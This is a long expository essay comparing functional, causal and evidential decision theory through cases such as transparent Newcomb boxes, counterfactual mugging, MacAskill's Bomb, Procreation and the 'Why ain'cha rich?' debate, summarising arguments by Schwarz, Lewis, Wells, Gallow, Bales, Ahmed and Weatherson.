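Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. She leaves with $1,001,000 if she takes both and $1,000,000 if she takes only the larger prize. Under CDT she takes both, as she would if the second box were opaque. Under EDT she also takes both, because she can already see what the boxes contain and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

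Under FDT she leaves the $1,000 behind. Say the predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that she would take that box alone on seeing it full, and that it is right 99% of the time. Say also that she would take both boxes if she found the second one empty. Her two policies for a full box then have these expected values:

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

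Schwarz thinks that under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent who can see that the second box is empty should still take it alone and leave with nothing. Whether this is right depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it considers only her response to a full box, her response to an empty one doesn't affect what the box contains, and she can take the $1,000. If it fills the box only for people who would take it alone even when it was empty, Schwarz is right.

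A defender of FDT will say that she is looking at a million dollars because she is someone who leaves the $1,000. A causalist can agree with that explanation and still point out that the million will not disappear if the defender takes both boxes.

### Paying after a lost coin toss

In counterfactual mugging, an agent is asked to pay for a reward that she already knows she won't get. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would have paid $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks her for the $100. She knows these rules, and she knows that the coin has landed tails.

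With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the policies compare as follows:

- Pay if asked: ½ × 0.99 × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,900
- Refuse if asked: ½ × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50

Paying is the better policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.5%. But once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses under CDT and EDT. She still pays under UDT and FDT. The hitchhiker who pays her driver has at least been rescued, but this agent gets nothing for her $100.

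The best defence compares her to someone who has lost a favourable bet. Before the toss she would have wanted to commit to paying, since that would have raised her expected winnings by $4,850. But people who lose bets have usually agreed to them, and she may not have heard of this one until the coin had landed. loops notes that a follower of CDT would not want to become a follower of FDT at that point.

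The example is harder to accept if the "coin" is deterministic. Suppose the predictor pays out if some distant digit of π is even and asks for money if it is odd. If the digit is odd, the agent could never have won. But if she gave even and odd equal credence beforehand, she still pays under UDT. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses such a case to argue that good habits and dispositions are no substitute for UDT. An agent who evaluates her dispositions after learning that the digit is odd gives no weight to the reward.

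### A thousand volunteers

In the November 2026 post about a thousand numbered agents, loops compares the designated volunteer to someone who has lost the toss in counterfactual mugging. Under the policy form of FDT, the volunteer pays $1 because she would have been rich with almost any other number. Making the other 999 rich gives her no reason to pay, since each agent cares only about her own money.

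Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify how the agents settle on one number. According to *loops*, they should still agree because they all run the same deterministic procedure. This requires them to break the tie while selecting a policy, without using their own numbers. If they could use their numbers, each could pick a policy that named somebody else, and nobody would volunteer.

Following FDT doesn't guarantee the good outcome, because the result depends heavily on how the agents break ties. Suppose they all followed FDT but broke ties differently, so that each in effect picked the volunteer's number at random and volunteered only if it was her own. There would be a 37% chance of no volunteers, and each agent's expected payoff would fall from about $999,000 to about $631,000.

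A commenter on the post, Gurkenglas, wonders whether a good decision theory needs to settle such ties, since the agents could toss coins. loops's agents have no access to randomness, but if they did, each would do best to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%. Each would then expect $992,000, about $7,000 less than with a single designated volunteer. But the agents wouldn't all have to break the tie in the same way, so random volunteering may be the more realistic solution.

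### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz's simplest example is a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and rarely threatens people who won't. You are certain you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone in future. Under CDT you pay the dollar, whereas under FDT you refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be threatened, and you are ruined. Schwarz objects that you can no longer avoid the threat.

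Being hard to blackmail is useful, but Schwarz points out that a follower of CDT can become so by having different desires. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse under CDT too, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

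MacAskill's Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes following the better policy fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you to forecast your choice. It put the bomb in Left if it forecast that you would take Right, and put nothing there if it forecast Left. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, it tells you that it forecast Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

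Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for you to lose as your life:

| | Cost now that the bomb is in Left | Expected cost of the policy before the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | D | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | $100 | about $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless dying would be worse than losing $10²⁶. Under FDT you therefore take Left and burn to death, whereas you pay the $100 under CDT and EDT. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT.

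MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the highest utility if you are certain which state of the world you are in and what each act would lead to. Some will object that nobody should be certain of anything empirical. He answers that you are certain of whatever is part of your evidence, and that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

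Guaranteed Payoffs is very plausible, but it rules out more than taking Left. It also rules out leaving the visible $1,000, paying after the coin lands tails, and paying the driver who has already rescued you from the desert. Anyone who thinks that a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay has to reject the principle, so appealing to it won't persuade them.

MacAskill's story also has a gap, which *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* identifies. The simulation is accurate only if it reads the same note as you. The predictor must then write the note before it knows the simulation's choice, so the note can't tell you whether there is a bomb. The story can be repaired if the predictor instead forecasts what you would do on finding a bomb and a note, and leaves them only if you would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* uses a similar version with transparent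 boxes, where taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that costs you a few hours of cleaning instead of $100. Both versions are consistent, and FDT still recommends Left.

Another reply is that you might be a simulation. In a response to Schwarz's blackmail case, a LessWrong user called dxu argued that if you would refuse to pay and the blackmailer nearly always foresees this, you are probably a hypothetical version of yourself in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real one. In Bomb, a simulated chooser who took Left would keep the bomb out of the real Left box, which could be a good reason to take Left. But this reply assumes you are unsure whether you are real, so it doesn't defend taking Left when you are certain that the bomb in front of you is real. A critic can also stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious.

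*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also criticizes examples that weigh death against $100, or ruin against $1, because such unequal stakes tempt people to play safe. This may explain some of the horror. But FDT would still recommend taking Left if it cost you only $200, so you would be paying $200 to avoid paying $100.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation case, unlike in the others, the agent's own policy could never have helped her. She is deciding whether to have a child, and is sure that having one would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would much rather exist miserably than not exist.

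Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose that never existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life 50, and a good life without children 100. Suppose her father would certainly have had a child if FDT recommended it, and had a 40% chance of having one anyway if it didn't. Under FDT she treats his choice as varying with hers:

- Have a child: 1 × 50 = 50
- Don't have a child: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

So she has the child and is miserable. A CDT follower with the same father takes her own existence as given, compares 50 with 100, and stays childless. FDT leads to the worse life here whenever there is less than a 50% chance that the father would have had a child anyway.

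artifax, a commenter on Schwarz's review, objected that the story leads to an infinite regress. If the father had a child for the same reason, his own father must have done so too, and so on back through every generation. artifax added that if the father's choice is only likely to match the agent's, FDT still does better because it makes her more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he had only ever meant imperfect correlations, so nothing in the story is impossible. He could not see any meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it. The two are counting different things. FDT may result in more people existing, but among those who exist and face the choice, followers of CDT have better lives.

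Heighn, who defended FDT in an online debate, called the case unfair because it punishes people for following FDT, whatever they decide. omnizoid replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that they could do better by following CDT and staying childless. Heighn answered that the choice was whether to have a child, not which rule to follow. An agent who follows FDT still has a child when she could stay childless and knows that doing so would give her a better life, though Heighn may be right that the case is a poor way to compare the rules.

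Procreation also removes a defence of FDT available in the other cases. Before the blackmailer or the bomb's predictor made a forecast, you would have had a causal reason to commit to the policy FDT recommends. The agent in Procreation never had such a reason, because her father had already made his choice by the time she existed. An engineer designing her today, with her interests in mind, would not give her FDT for this decision. She can justify having the child only by evaluating her choice as if her own existence were still uncertain.

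### The reply from rarity

The usual defence of FDT is that people with the right policy almost never end up in these situations. Someone who would take Left will find a bomb there once in a trillion trillion times, and will otherwise save $100. On this view, judging FDT by the one bad case is like deciding whether to buy lottery tickets by looking only at the winning one. artifax went further for predictors that never make mistakes, arguing that someone who would refuse to pay could not receive a blackmail threat, so it would be pointless to ask how she should respond to one.

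Schwarz agrees that, averaged over a population, selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT. He thinks a better test is which rule gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. By that test CDT generally does better, though he says he can't prove it is the right test.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which appeared on the blog Bentham's Bulldog in the first half of 2026, restarted the argument. It claims that the rarity of Bomb "doesn't matter", because a theory of rational choice has to give the right answer in unlikely situations too. A comparison with lotteries supports this claim. Buying a ticket is usually a bad idea, but someone who already knows her ticket will win should buy it. Similarly, the agent in Bomb already knows about the bomb.

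The essay also describes a case in which the bad choice isn't rare at all. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to see whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. It wakes you only if it forecasts that you would, and it is right 99.9% of the time. Thirty years after waking, you have to decide. If waking is worth W to you and losing the leg costs L, the policies compare as follows:

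- Cut it off: 0.999 × (W − L)
- Keep it: 0.001 × W

Cutting off the leg is the better policy unless losing it would cancel almost all the value of waking up. Under FDT, you and nearly everyone else with your policy therefore cut it off.

The cases vary enormously in how often someone who follows FDT has to make the sacrifice:

| Case | What she gives up | How often she has to |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Her life, to save $100 | Once in a trillion trillion times |
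| Numbered volunteers | $1 | Once in 1,000 times |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | Half the time |
| Transparent boxes | $1,000 | 99% of the time |
| The leg | A leg | 99.9% of the time |

In the last two cases, people who would refuse the sacrifice rarely get to make the choice. Rarity can't explain why the sacrifice is rational in all five cases, because the sacrifice is routine in some of them. In all five, the policy has a higher expected value before the agent learns which situation she is in, and rarity is only one possible reason for that.

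The rarity of the bomb case is a good answer to the charge that FDT is a dangerous policy to have. If you valued your life at $1 billion, a policy of taking Left would cost you an expected 10⁻¹⁵ dollars. But the critic is asking which box to take, and rarity gives you no reason to take Left once you are sure about the bomb. Intuitions about events this improbable may also be unreliable, since a real person who read such a note would suspect a hoax, but that gives you no reason to take Left either.

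### Are these two questions or one?

Some defenders of FDT deny that the two questions have different answers. Heighn argued that you can only do something if you have a decision procedure that does it, so an act is wise if and only if you should want to be an agent who performs it. When omnizoid described a predictor who creates only people who will cut off their legs, Heighn replied that your decision procedure makes the choice twice, once when you decide and once in the predictor's head. omnizoid answered that you only make decisions after you exist, and that nothing you do then could have prevented your existence.

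Heighn is right that performing an act and being an agent who performs it go together, but that doesn't make every benefit of being such an agent a reason to perform the act. Waking from the sleep is a benefit of being disposed to cut off your leg, but you will already have had that benefit for thirty years when you pick up the knife. Heighn also needs the premise that an act is rational if it belongs to the best policy, which critics of FDT reject. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid had accused FDT's defenders of "asking the wrong question", since nobody denies that one-boxers are better off on average.

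The replies to the 2026 essay concede more to the critics. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to extortion. A criminal who encrypts a company's data and demands $100 loses money if the company refuses to pay, so the criminal attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company with a firm policy of refusing will almost never be attacked, but if the criminal misjudges it, following the policy means losing the data. The post summarizes the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and says the word "rational" probably can't settle which of them is correct.

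This comparison makes the sacrifice easier to understand, because firms and governments adopt policies of never paying ransoms. But they usually do so because they expect to face more criminals, and Schwarz's cases exclude that motive. Game theory does not favour the policy view either. Many game theorists dismiss a threat if its maker would have no reason to carry it out when the time came, and by that standard a company that will never face another attack should pay the ransom.

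*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* gives up the claim that taking Left is rational. It instead asks readers to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. In its version of Bomb, a terrified person who has made this commitment reaches for the safe box, finds he can't betray his past self, and takes the box with the bomb. On this account, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and FDT's defenders have been studying how to make one's future self act irrationally when that is beneficial. The post's author thinks this framing ultimately fails and that FDT's defenders are closer to the truth, but offers it as a way to accept their advice without their more controversial claims.

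A causalist can accept nearly all of that. If the commitment prevents you from taking Right, you have no choice left for a decision rule to evaluate. If you can still take Right, you need a reason not to, and having made the commitment is a reason only if you care about keeping it. The person in the story does care, and says he would hate himself if he broke it. Someone who cared enough would take Left under CDT as well.

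The defenders' replies therefore either change the question or assume that an act is rational if it follows from a rational policy. The critics assume that once you know what each act will bring, nothing else matters to the choice. The critics' premise has more independent support, because people who disagree about the ordinary Newcomb problem can agree on it. It is hardest to accept in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where many people who would never take the bomb in Left think that the rescued traveller should pay. They could appeal to gratitude, but if she cares only about money and survival, they have to explain why the past rescue gives her a reason to pay when the past forecast gives you no reason to take Left.

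## Does the greater wealth of one-boxers count against two-boxing?

Anyone who faces Newcomb's problem can foresee that one-boxers will usually leave much richer than two-boxers. Many one-boxers think this shows that two-boxing is irrational. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this makes one-boxing rational.

### From average returns to rational choice

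If many people face a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxers will average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out in four steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, the average return to one-boxing is higher than the average return to two-boxing.
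2. Everyone can see that step 1 is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. A causalist can accept all four steps of their argument, provided "worse" means only "worse on average". The conclusion follows only if one also assumes that it is rational to choose in whichever way everyone knows does better on average.

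Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe first suggests that she was just unlucky. Erica answers that Chloe's bad luck was predictable. She argues that if they each repeated their choice many times, her own average winnings would almost certainly be close to $900,000 and Chloe's close to $101,000, and that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose every time.

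Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that defining a rational option as one with the highest expected return assumes that CDT is false, because expected return in this sense is what EDT tells people to maximise. Wells thinks the argument from wealth is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't. Two-boxers can answer this version by offering a better explanation of the difference in wealth.

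### Lewis's reply

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), gave the standard reply that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." When a typical two-boxer chose, the opaque box was already empty, so she could have $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. A typical one-boxer could have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and she took the smaller sum. Lewis agreed with Gibbard and Harper that someone good at predicting behaviour can arrange for irrational people to get rich. He described the irrational choice as "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before anyone chooses.

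Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor responds to what people choose, not to how they reach that choice, so it penalises them for two-boxing and not for being rational. Lewis wouldn't have disputed that description of the predictor, but he thought two-boxing was the rational choice.

He hoped at first that both sides could accept the general moral. Whatever rationality turns out to be, it seems that a good enough predictor could reward people for lacking it. He then found that this fails for EDT. Imagine that the predictor changes its policy and announces that it will leave a million only for people who are about to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. With the usual sums, one-boxing has the higher expected utility under EDT when it raises the agent's credence in the million by more than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

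- If one-boxing were irrational, the million would almost certainly be there for one-boxers and missing for two-boxers, which would make one-boxing rational.
- If two-boxing were irrational, the million would go to two-boxers, which would make two-boxing rational.
- If the options were tied, nobody would get a million, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000, so they wouldn't be tied.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no predictor could carry out this policy while the agent believed the announcement. The predictor makes a choice rational under EDT by announcing a large enough reward for it. A follower of EDT therefore can't be in the two-boxer's position of being sure, when she chooses, that the predictor has reserved the riches for people who choose wrongly.

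Lewis called the result a standoff. Two-boxers think the wealth of one-boxers proves nothing, one-boxers think it proves a great deal, and both positions are consistent.

### Opportunities and decisions

Wells develops Lewis's reply by distinguishing two reasons people do well, their opportunities and their decisions. In a game Wells calls Bluecomb, the boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the million is there only if a reliable observer judged yesterday that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Green always gets the most money available, while Blue, though much richer, leaves $1,000 behind every time.

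Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains and predicts one-boxing for those with a certain neural property, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Wells argues that this property explains why one-boxers are richer, just as eye colour explains why Blue is richer. The wealth of either group is therefore no evidence that its members choose well.

Bluecomb shows that the richer of two groups isn't always the more rational, but a one-boxer doesn't have to claim that it is. Players of Bluecomb know their own eye colour, so their choices give them no new evidence about what is in the opaque box. As Wells points out, EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is evidence about it. A one-boxer can restrict the argument from wealth to cases where the agent's choice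 gives her such evidence.

Ahmed, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, questions the claim that two-boxers lacked an opportunity. He compares them with Jones, a character in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known examples. Black wants Jones to perform some act, and will force him to do it if he foresees that Jones would otherwise decide against it. Black predicts that Jones will decide to perform the act on his own, so he does nothing, and Jones performs it. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to do otherwise. But if we hold Black's prediction fixed, as Lewis holds fixed the contents of the box, nothing would have stopped Jones from deciding differently. Ahmed concludes that people who think Jones lacked the opportunity cannot use Lewis's defence of two-boxers. A causalist can reply that Jones did have the opportunity, which is an unpopular view of these examples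 but not an absurd one.

The philosopher Adam Bales thinks the argument ends in deadlock. He proposes a condition for comparing people's returns fairly, which is that their circumstances must be the same except for their decisions and whatever their decisions make a difference to. Both sides can accept this condition, and it explains why comparing Blue with Green is unfair. But they disagree about what it is to make a difference:

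- For a causalist, a decision makes a difference only to what it influences. The contents of the box must therefore be the same for both people, and the two-boxer gets $1,000 more.
- For an evidentialist, a decision also makes a difference to what it is evidence about. The contents may therefore vary with the choice, and with a 90% accurate predictor the one-boxer gets $799,000 more on average.

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument works only if one rejects the causalist's reading, and Bales thinks that anyone who does so has in effect already rejected CDT. He makes the same criticism of a simple argument for CDT based on the principle that people should choose according to the difference their acts make. Evidentialists can also accept this principle under their own reading.

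Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock with a different case. A perfect predictor called Houdini fills three crates, and the agent takes one. People who take crate A get $1,000,000, while people who take crate C find that all three crates were empty. CDT nevertheless seems to lead a self-aware agent to take C. She rules out A because B would contain more than A if Houdini had predicted A, and the same amount otherwise. She then knows that he didn't predict A. C would contain more than B if he had predicted B, and the same amount if he had predicted C, so she rules out B as well.

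Two-boxers can defend their choice in Newcomb's problem by saying that they do better than one-boxers would with the same boxes. In the crate case, someone who takes crate C does no better than she would have done by taking crate A, because both were empty. Hare and Hedden thought this left the causalist without a defence. Bales replies that the person who took C did no worse either, so the only way to criticise her is to compare her with people who had full crates, a comparison the causalist still regards as unfair.

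### Wealth held and wealth created

A causalist who says only that the comparison is unfair leaves it unclear how being rational would help anyone. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe doesn't want to say that rationality has nothing to do with riches, so she looks for a better account of how they are connected.

Chloe holds the circumstances fixed. Someone who always takes one box can expect to find the million 90% of the time, but they would have been $1,000 richer on each of those occasions if they had taken both boxes. She therefore proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more over the same series of rounds.

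Erica tests Chloe's proposal on a game with two doors. The predictor puts $100 behind the white door if it forecasts that the player will choose black, and behind the black door if it forecasts white. It is right 80% of the time. Someone who always chooses black will average $20 a game, but would have averaged $80 by choosing white in the same games. The reverse is true for someone who always chooses white. Both choices are therefore irrational on Chloe's proposal, but the player has to choose one.

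Chloe then tries evaluating strategies that choose each door with some probability. If she thinks she is equally likely to choose either door, both look equally good to her. But the predictor may foresee which door she ends up choosing, and then she still averages only $20. To avoid this problem, she suggests calculating what her strategy would earn if nobody could predict her.

Erica replies with a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor forecast Y and nothing if it forecast X, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The two envelopes look equally good to Chloe when she is seven-eighths likely to take X, so she adopts that strategy. She averages $11.25, while Erica always takes Y and gets $20. Chloe can't defend her result by describing how well she would have done against a less accurate predictor, because she knows how accurate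 this one is.

Her final proposal is to let each person face the rounds she would really expect to face, but to judge her by the wealth her choices create. Let R(B given A) be the average return from choosing B on the occasions that someone who chooses A would expect to face. The loss from choosing A is then:

Loss(A) = R(the alternative given A) − R(A given A)

Chloe says a person should choose whichever of two options has the smaller loss. A negative loss means the choice made the person richer than the alternative would have.

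| Game | Choice | Average return | Return from the alternative on the same occasions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Doors | Black or white | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelopes | X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelopes | Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

This rule recommends two boxes and permits either door. It also recommends envelope X, which on average leaves the person who takes it with half as much money as envelope Y does. Chloe accepts this result because she doesn't think wealth is a sign of rationality. An heir may have a larger fortune than a good investor, but we judge the heir's investments by comparing his fortune with what it would have been if he had invested differently.

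Erica asks why they can't measure what each of them earned by how much richer she was after playing than before. Chloe answers with a version in which the predictor pays the million into a player's bank account the day before, and the player then decides only whether to take the extra $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 wouldn't change Erica's fortune in that version, yet both think the decision is the same as in the original. Chloe concludes that a person's earnings are the difference between her actual fortune and the one she would have had if she had chosen otherwise.

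This gives causalists a reasonable account of why they care about money and still take both boxes. It won't persuade a one-boxer, because it relies on the causalist's reading of what would have happened otherwise. Erica thinks that one-boxing deserves credit for the millions because it is evidence that they are there, and she still thinks so at the end of the conversation. The causalist's position is also harder to accept in the envelope game than in Newcomb's problem, because X doesn't dominate Y, so Chloe can't say that she would have been worse off with Y whatever the predictor had done.

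### Betting on the Yankees

If greater average wealth shows that a rule is rational, evidentialists have to apply the same standard when they are the poorer group. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed such a case in 2008. The New York Yankees win 90% of their games against the Boston Red Sox, and you must bet on one of the teams before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win your bet.

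Suppose you hear an announcement that you will win your bet. Under EDT you prefer the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1. If you hear that you will lose, you still prefer the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 instead of $2. You therefore always bet on a team that loses nine games out of ten. Under CDT, according to Arntzenius, you ignore the announcement and bet on the Yankees.

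| Bet | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox | +$2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games | −$0.70 |

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Wells also rejects the example and explains the problem with the averages. Before the announcement, you expect to do worse by betting on the Red Sox, but EDT doesn't yet recommend it. After the announcement, EDT does recommend it, but by then you expect to do better by betting on them. So EDT never recommends a bet that you expect, at that time, to do worse.

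Wells adds that CDT favours the Yankees only while you think they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. If you have heard that you will lose your bet, you should expect the team you don't bet on to win, so CDT favours whichever team you don't expect to bet on.

According to Schwarz's blog post, also titled *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed later defended EDT by arguing that an outcome counts as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from her evidence when she chooses. Once she knows that she will win, the $2 bet is foreseeably better, and the average over all games doesn't matter. The same reply applies to the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where followers of EDT usually end up with only $1,000. An agent who can see that one box is empty can't foresee getting a million dollars from it, whatever she does.

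Schwarz asks why this sense of "foreseeable" is the right one for judging decision rules. Ahmed calculates what is foreseeable from the agent's credences conditional on each act at the time of choice, and EDT ranks acts the same way. Schwarz concludes that the argument "has EDT as a premise". The original appeal to rich one-boxers seemed not to need that premise, since anyone could observe that they went home with more money. But the same kind of observation favors betting on the Yankees, since people who do so go home with more money than people who bet on the Red Sox.

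The table makes the difficulty for evidentialists clearer. Red Sox bettors do better in each column, but Yankees bettors do better overall because they are in the favourable column more often. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better whether the box is full or empty, but one-boxers do better overall because their box is usually full. Evidentialists compare people within a column in the betting case and across columns in Newcomb's problem. They can justify the difference by pointing out that the bettor knows which column she is in and the chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't. This distinction is principled, but a causalist will ask why the chooser's ignorance should matter when she knows that two-boxing is better in both columns.

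Schwarz thinks we should compare only people who face the same choice, which requires that everything relevant outside their control is the same. He imagines a dinner where people who have endorsed CDT can order from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would treat the better meals as evidence for CDT. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers by Schwarz's standard, but he admits that he can't justify the standard without assuming his own side of the dispute. He thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT are in the same position, and that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

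### Wells's fair coin

Wells thinks one such argument succeeds and counts against EDT. It begins with a game in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same opportunities, so the first group is richer because it chooses better.

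In Wells's full version, called Newcomb Coin Toss, a predictor arrives after the coin has settled what is in the box. It forecasts whether the player will buy the box or take it for free, and then sets a light:

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | On or off, by coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Light off |

The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she buys, the box must contain the cheque, because the light would have been off with a bill. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, there is a two-thirds chance of the cheque. With the light off, the chance of a cheque is one-third if she buys and zero if she doesn't. Her expected returns under EDT are therefore:

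| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Whichever she sees, EDT recommends paying $3,000 for a box that she could have for free. Before looking, she can work out that she will pay this and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so EDT recommends paying the fee. Paying for the box never changes what is in it, so a follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

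The predictor doesn't influence the contents of the box, so the evidentialist can't blame her losses on a worse box. Wells concludes that CDT gives rational advice in this case and EDT doesn't.

An evidentialist might say that she loses only because she can't commit to a plan in advance. If she could, EDT would recommend committing to skip the fee and take the box for free, and she would do as well as the causalist. Wells replies that the causalist can't commit in advance either and still makes money, so this inability can't explain why the evidentialist does worse.

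Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also claims to have a case in which the two have equal opportunities and the causalist ends up poorer. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects partly that the two players aren't in the same situation when they decide about the fee. The evidentialist expects to follow EDT later and the causalist expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen.

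Weatherson thinks this reply would also undermine the original argument against two-boxing. If different expectations make a comparison of wealth unfair, the comparison in Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since a committed two-boxer thinks the opaque box is probably empty and a committed one-boxer thinks it is probably full.

Ahmed's complaint still matters, because the evidentialist who pays the fee in Wells's case is choosing her best option, given what she will do later. A causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second choice would pay it too. But the later choice still counts against the evidentialist's rule. She needs protection from that rule because it would have her pay for a box she could take for free.

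### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson gives another case, in which the players don't differ in what they expect of themselves. A fair coin lands, and the chooser sees the result but the predictor doesn't. She then announces "Up" or "Down". The predictor hears this and guesses how the coin landed. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin | Announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
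|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

The predictor wants to guess correctly. Before the coin lands, it forecasts with near-perfect accuracy what she would announce after heads and after tails. If it expects the same announcement either way, it learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random. It also guesses at random if she announces something it didn't forecast.

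After heads, she should say "Up" under any sensible rule, because she gets at least 40 for "Up" and nothing for "Down". The rules differ on what she should say after tails. If the predictor expects "Up" after tails, it guesses at random, so "Up" is worth 34 on average and "Down" 22. If it expects "Down" after tails, "Up" makes it guess heads and gets her 40, while "Down" makes it guess tails and gets her 44.

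A follower of EDT assumes that the predictor has foreseen her choice, so she compares 34 for "Up" with 44 for "Down" and says "Down". Under Gallow's revised causal rule, "Up" has a loss of 22 − 34 = −12 and "Down" has a loss of 40 − 44 = −4, so she says "Up". Their average winnings are:

- EDT: ½ × 40 + ½ × 44 = 42
- Gallow's rule: ½ × 220 + ½ × 34 = 127

The follower of EDT does slightly better after tails and far worse after heads. Her announcement reveals how the coin landed, so the predictor never makes the mistake that would pay her 400. The predictor can still make that mistake with someone who always says "Up", because her announcement doesn't reveal how the coin landed.

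Weatherson doesn't think this refutes EDT or supports Gallow's rule, which still earns less than EDT in Newcomb's problem. Some causal rules also do no better than EDT here. Arntzenius and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson have defended versions of CDT that recommend "Down" after tails, as EDT does. Weatherson objects to inferring greater rationality from greater average wealth. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, followers of EDT would be richer on average, but neither rule's recommendations would change. That payoff is available only after heads, when both rules recommend "Up", so it has no bearing on what to do after tails, the only case where they disagree.

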